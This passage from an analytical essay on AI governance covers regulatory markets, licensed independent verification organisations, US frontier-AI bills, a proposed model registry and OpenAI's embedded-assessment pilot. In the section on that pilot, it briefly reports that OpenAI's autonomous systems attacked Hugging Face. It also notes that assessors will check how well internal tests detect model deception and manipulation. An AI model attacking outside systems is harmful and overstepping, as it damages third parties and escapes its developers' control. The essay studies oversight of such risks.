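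Before the essay appeared, Hadfield and Clark discussed the same risk in their 2026 article, accepting that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They answer that government could revoke licences and compare data from several regulators, and that regulators would also have a reason to expose cheating by their competitors. Government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies.

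This answer is less convincing for frontier AI, which has few developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. A regulator with so few possible customers would find it harder to be strict, because it would depend on keeping each one. They also concede that their proposal cannot make up for a government's lack of political will.

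### Bills that use related ideas

California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. It failed in the 2026 session, according to AI Frontiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that Hadfield advises, supported the bill. Unlike a regulatory market, the bill would have let developers choose whether to take part, and a private organisation, not government, would have set the standards. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets the outcomes, but companies still choose whether to take part.

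A federal proposal is closer in some ways. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (Mintz, *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition*, 2026). Hadfield says on her website that the draft contains elements of the regulatory markets proposal. The clearest similarity is in section 112, which would require large frontier developers to hire IVOs licensed by a federal centre (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Some in the industry objected to the draft's auditing and data-sharing rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one critic who called the auditing "aggressive".

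Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists requirements for two groups of developers. Large developers would publish their plans for managing risk and undergo yearly audits. Very large developers would also need licensed IVOs to assess whether their plans were good enough to reduce catastrophic risks. IVOs would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. These rules could partly address the "own referees" objection.

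Compulsory checks by licensed private bodies are central to a regulatory market. But under the FRONTIER Act, developers would write the plans that IVOs assess, whereas in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, government sets the outcomes and private regulators develop the requirements. Hadfield and Clark criticise laws that leave companies to identify and manage their own risks, so the bill combines part of their mechanism with an approach they consider inadequate. The similarities do not show that the bill's drafters took the idea from them, because the policy writer Dean Ball also proposed a related system, which Fathom turned into model legislation.

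The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

States have also taken up the idea. AI Frontiers reports that Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs and that Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a pilot scheme. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help developers in court but would not fully protect them from liability. The pilot could provide early evidence of whether IVOs remain strict with the developers that pay them.

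## Hadfield's later comments on self-governance and voluntary commitments

Hadfield and Clark designed regulatory markets partly because they thought governments were leaving too much to industry. Hadfield has made this criticism since 2019, and she sharpened it while still advising OpenAI. Her main objection concerns accountability, because the public has little control over how much risk AI companies take, even if those companies understand their systems better than anyone else.

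### Statements during the role

In December 2019, Clark and Hadfield considered self-regulation useful but thought it lacked political accountability. By April 2023 they were firmer, writing that overreliance on it "fails to hold producers and users of AI systems accountable to democratic demands". Their main reason was that many decisions about AI, such as how much economic or political instability to accept in return for greater efficiency, depend on values as well as technical knowledge. Democracies normally settle such questions through laws and institutions that are accountable to citizens.

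Hadfield and Clark also thought that experience had weakened the case for voluntary codes. By 2020, calls for formal regulation were widespread. They attributed this partly to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which millions of Facebook profiles were harvested for use in the 2016 US presidential election.

Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations on the 2023 paper, and Clark worked at Anthropic, so both were criticising an approach that gave their own companies a lot of freedom. The paper shows that Hadfield's role did not stop her from criticising self-regulation in public, but it does not show whether she made the same argument inside OpenAI.

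### A national registry for large models

In July 2023, Hadfield proposed a national registry for large AI models in an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Her co-authors were Tino Cuéllar, then the endowment's president, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. She was probably still advising OpenAI. The proposal would have covered models just beyond the company's GPT-4, then the largest available.

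Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains how the registry would work. Before deploying a frontier model in a country, a developer would have to tell the government:

- how much computing power and data it used to train the model, and how many parameters the model has
- what the training data was and where it came from
- what tests it has run, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks

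The model would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. Developers could face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers. The three authors chose the threshold because government knowledge ended there, though models did not necessarily become dangerous at that point.

Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work. Developers, including those based abroad, would then need to register to keep their customers. The registry would give government an "off-switch", since suspending a model's registration would quickly halt its deployment. Hadfield leaves some practical questions open, such as whether software should check the registration every time it uses a model.

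Hadfield defended the registry at a Brookings Institution webinar on 14 September 2023, calling it a "seed crystal" for a future regulator. The organisers introduced her only by her Toronto post, and it is unclear whether she was still an advisor to OpenAI. She expected licences, standards and liability rules to follow, but did not want to start with licences because nobody yet knew which safeguards to require.

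Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had questioned the value of a registry earlier in the event, saying that so few companies could train the largest models that the government basically knew who they were. Hadfield disagreed that this was enough, pointing out that outsiders knew the size and training data of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, but not those of the newest models. This is a good answer to Lieu, since a list of companies would not tell officials what those companies had built or how they had tested it.

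Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for self-regulation alongside existing laws. He thought promises to the White House or Congress were "not really all that voluntary", because companies knew stricter measures might follow if they refused. Hadfield agreed with him about using existing agencies and liability law and not rushing into licensing. But she worried that academics could not reproduce or properly test the largest models, which left government dependent on the companies for information.

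The moderator, economist Anton Korinek, mentioned that several AI companies had recently promised to keep the US government informed about their most advanced systems. Hadfield did not comment on those promises at the event. Her registry would have replaced this kind of voluntary disclosure with a legal duty.

The Biden administration introduced part of that duty in October 2023 with an executive order. It required developers to notify the government when they trained models above a certain size and to share safety test results, but it did not specify which tests to run. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025, and Hadfield wrote in her 2026 article that the United States had no registration system specifically for AI. The repeal shows that government rules can also be short-lived, especially if Congress has not passed them into law.

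### Publications since the role ended

Hadfield wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others. On her website, she describes it as outlining governance approaches to the risks of rapidly advancing AI. Because it is a joint paper, it is weaker evidence of her own position than her solo 2026 article on legal infrastructure.

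In October 2024, she published an opinion piece in *Fortune* on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Its title warned of "millions of invisible law-free AI agents". She develops the point in the 2026 article, where she proposes registering agents as well as models so that if an agent breaks a contract, the other party knows whom to sue. Companies could set up private registers, but these could govern only their members and the parties to a transaction. Anyone else harmed by an agent would need a public register. This is a practical limit on self-governance, separate from the argument about democracy.

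The 2026 *Jurimetrics* article contains the fullest version of that argument. Hadfield and Clark had already called the problem a "democratic deficit" in the 2023 paper. In 2026 they moved the term into the abstract, where they also replaced "industry self-regulation" with overreliance on industry "to provide technical standards". Their criticism therefore clearly applies to binding laws as well as voluntary promises. The EU's AI Act is compulsory, for example, but private standards bodies will write much of the technical detail, and companies that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

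Private standards have sometimes worked well. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body in the United States, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Hadfield and Clark see little need for democratic oversight in such cases, because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. People agree less about AI. A hiring system can be fair by one statistical measure and unfair by another, and no system can satisfy every measure at once, so choosing between them is partly a political decision.

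Hadfield and Clark also question how open the standards bodies are. Engineers write most standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and many of them work for companies that will use those standards. The public has to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards, under a licence that barred them from sharing copies. Under one ISO standard, businesses are to set objectives such as fairness and assess their effects on people, but each business decides what fairness means in technical terms.

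Greater openness would not satisfy them, because private bodies would still be making political choices. This objection is harder to apply to the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did. But an EU office led the drafting and consulted academics and civil society groups, so the code had more public input than an ordinary industry standard.

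Hadfield does not object to private rule-making in itself. In the article she wrote alone, she cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American securities brokers. It can fine or expel its members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its rules. She argues that in AI, companies and standards bodies have been "left to decide the level of acceptable risk" with little government oversight. She thinks this matters less in fields such as food safety, where the risks are well understood.

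Her position has therefore changed less than the wording suggests. Since before she joined OpenAI, she has wanted government to set the outcomes and private organisations to develop the methods. She has mainly changed how she describes the alternative, which she presented in 2019 as a useful approach with a weakness and in 2023 as one that fails on accountability.

### The case for self-governance

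Companies can act faster than governments. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the EU did not adopt it until 2024, and the standards bodies were not due to finish their work until 2026. Companies also have most of the expertise, as Hadfield accepts.

Perhaps the strongest argument for voluntary commitments is that a company can give researchers much more access to its models without waiting for a new law. Researchers who test a model through its public interface cannot see how the developer trained or filtered it, and may not know if the developer changes it later.

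These are good reasons to involve companies in regulation, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may know how to estimate the likelihood that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, but that does not give the engineer's employer the authority to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf. Being able to make commitments quickly is also less valuable if companies can drop them just as quickly.

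Voluntary schemes can still be useful experiments. In 2023 Hadfield said nobody knew which safeguards to require, and a company that tries different kinds of oversight could help governments find out. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry. Hadfield and Clark write that in a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* essay he supported a regulatory market in companies that test AI.

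The US government has recently relied more on companies' promises. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The agreement focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a largely positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves some questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. This objection is close to Hadfield's concern about who decides what is safe enough.

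### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's new programme of outside assessments is a useful test of these arguments. On 12 September 2026, just after Anthropic made a similar promise, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Both promises followed public concern over an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

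GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, makes a strong case for this kind of access. Many risks depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally, which outside tests cannot show. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear process for raising urgent concerns. A day later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them.

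On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their work covers areas such as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

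The access is narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". It also pointed out that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

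Months before the pilot, Hadfield wrote in her 2026 article that AI companies already hired outside organisations to test their models, but that in a regulatory market government would also regulate the testers. The table applies this distinction to OpenAI's programme, but the analysis is not Hadfield's.

| | Regulatory market | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Government sets the required outcomes | OpenAI publishes its priorities for assessors |
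| Participation | The law requires it | OpenAI chooses to take part |
| Control of assessors | Government can suspend or revoke their licences | OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
| Serious failings | The company can face penalties | Assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information |

The pilot partly meets the need for independent checking. Assessors can examine internal models and training processes that outsiders cannot study, and their findings could show the public whether OpenAI's own safety tests are reliable. The work may also help with the lack of technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark describe. If the assessors discover which internal evidence is most informative, governments could use that knowledge to write better requirements.

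The pilot does not resolve the democratic problem. Much of the criticism of it concerns access, but even if the assessors had access to every document and employee, OpenAI would still decide what level of risk was acceptable. No public body has set an outcome that OpenAI's models must meet, and the assessors cannot stop a release.

Participation is also voluntary, though OpenAI is under some pressure to take part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to act. He also reports that the company presents the programme as fulfilling its White House commitments, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise. This partly supports Thierer's view that promises to government matter. But it also shows the weakness of relying on them, since OpenAI could offer less access than Altman promised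 without breaking any legal duty.
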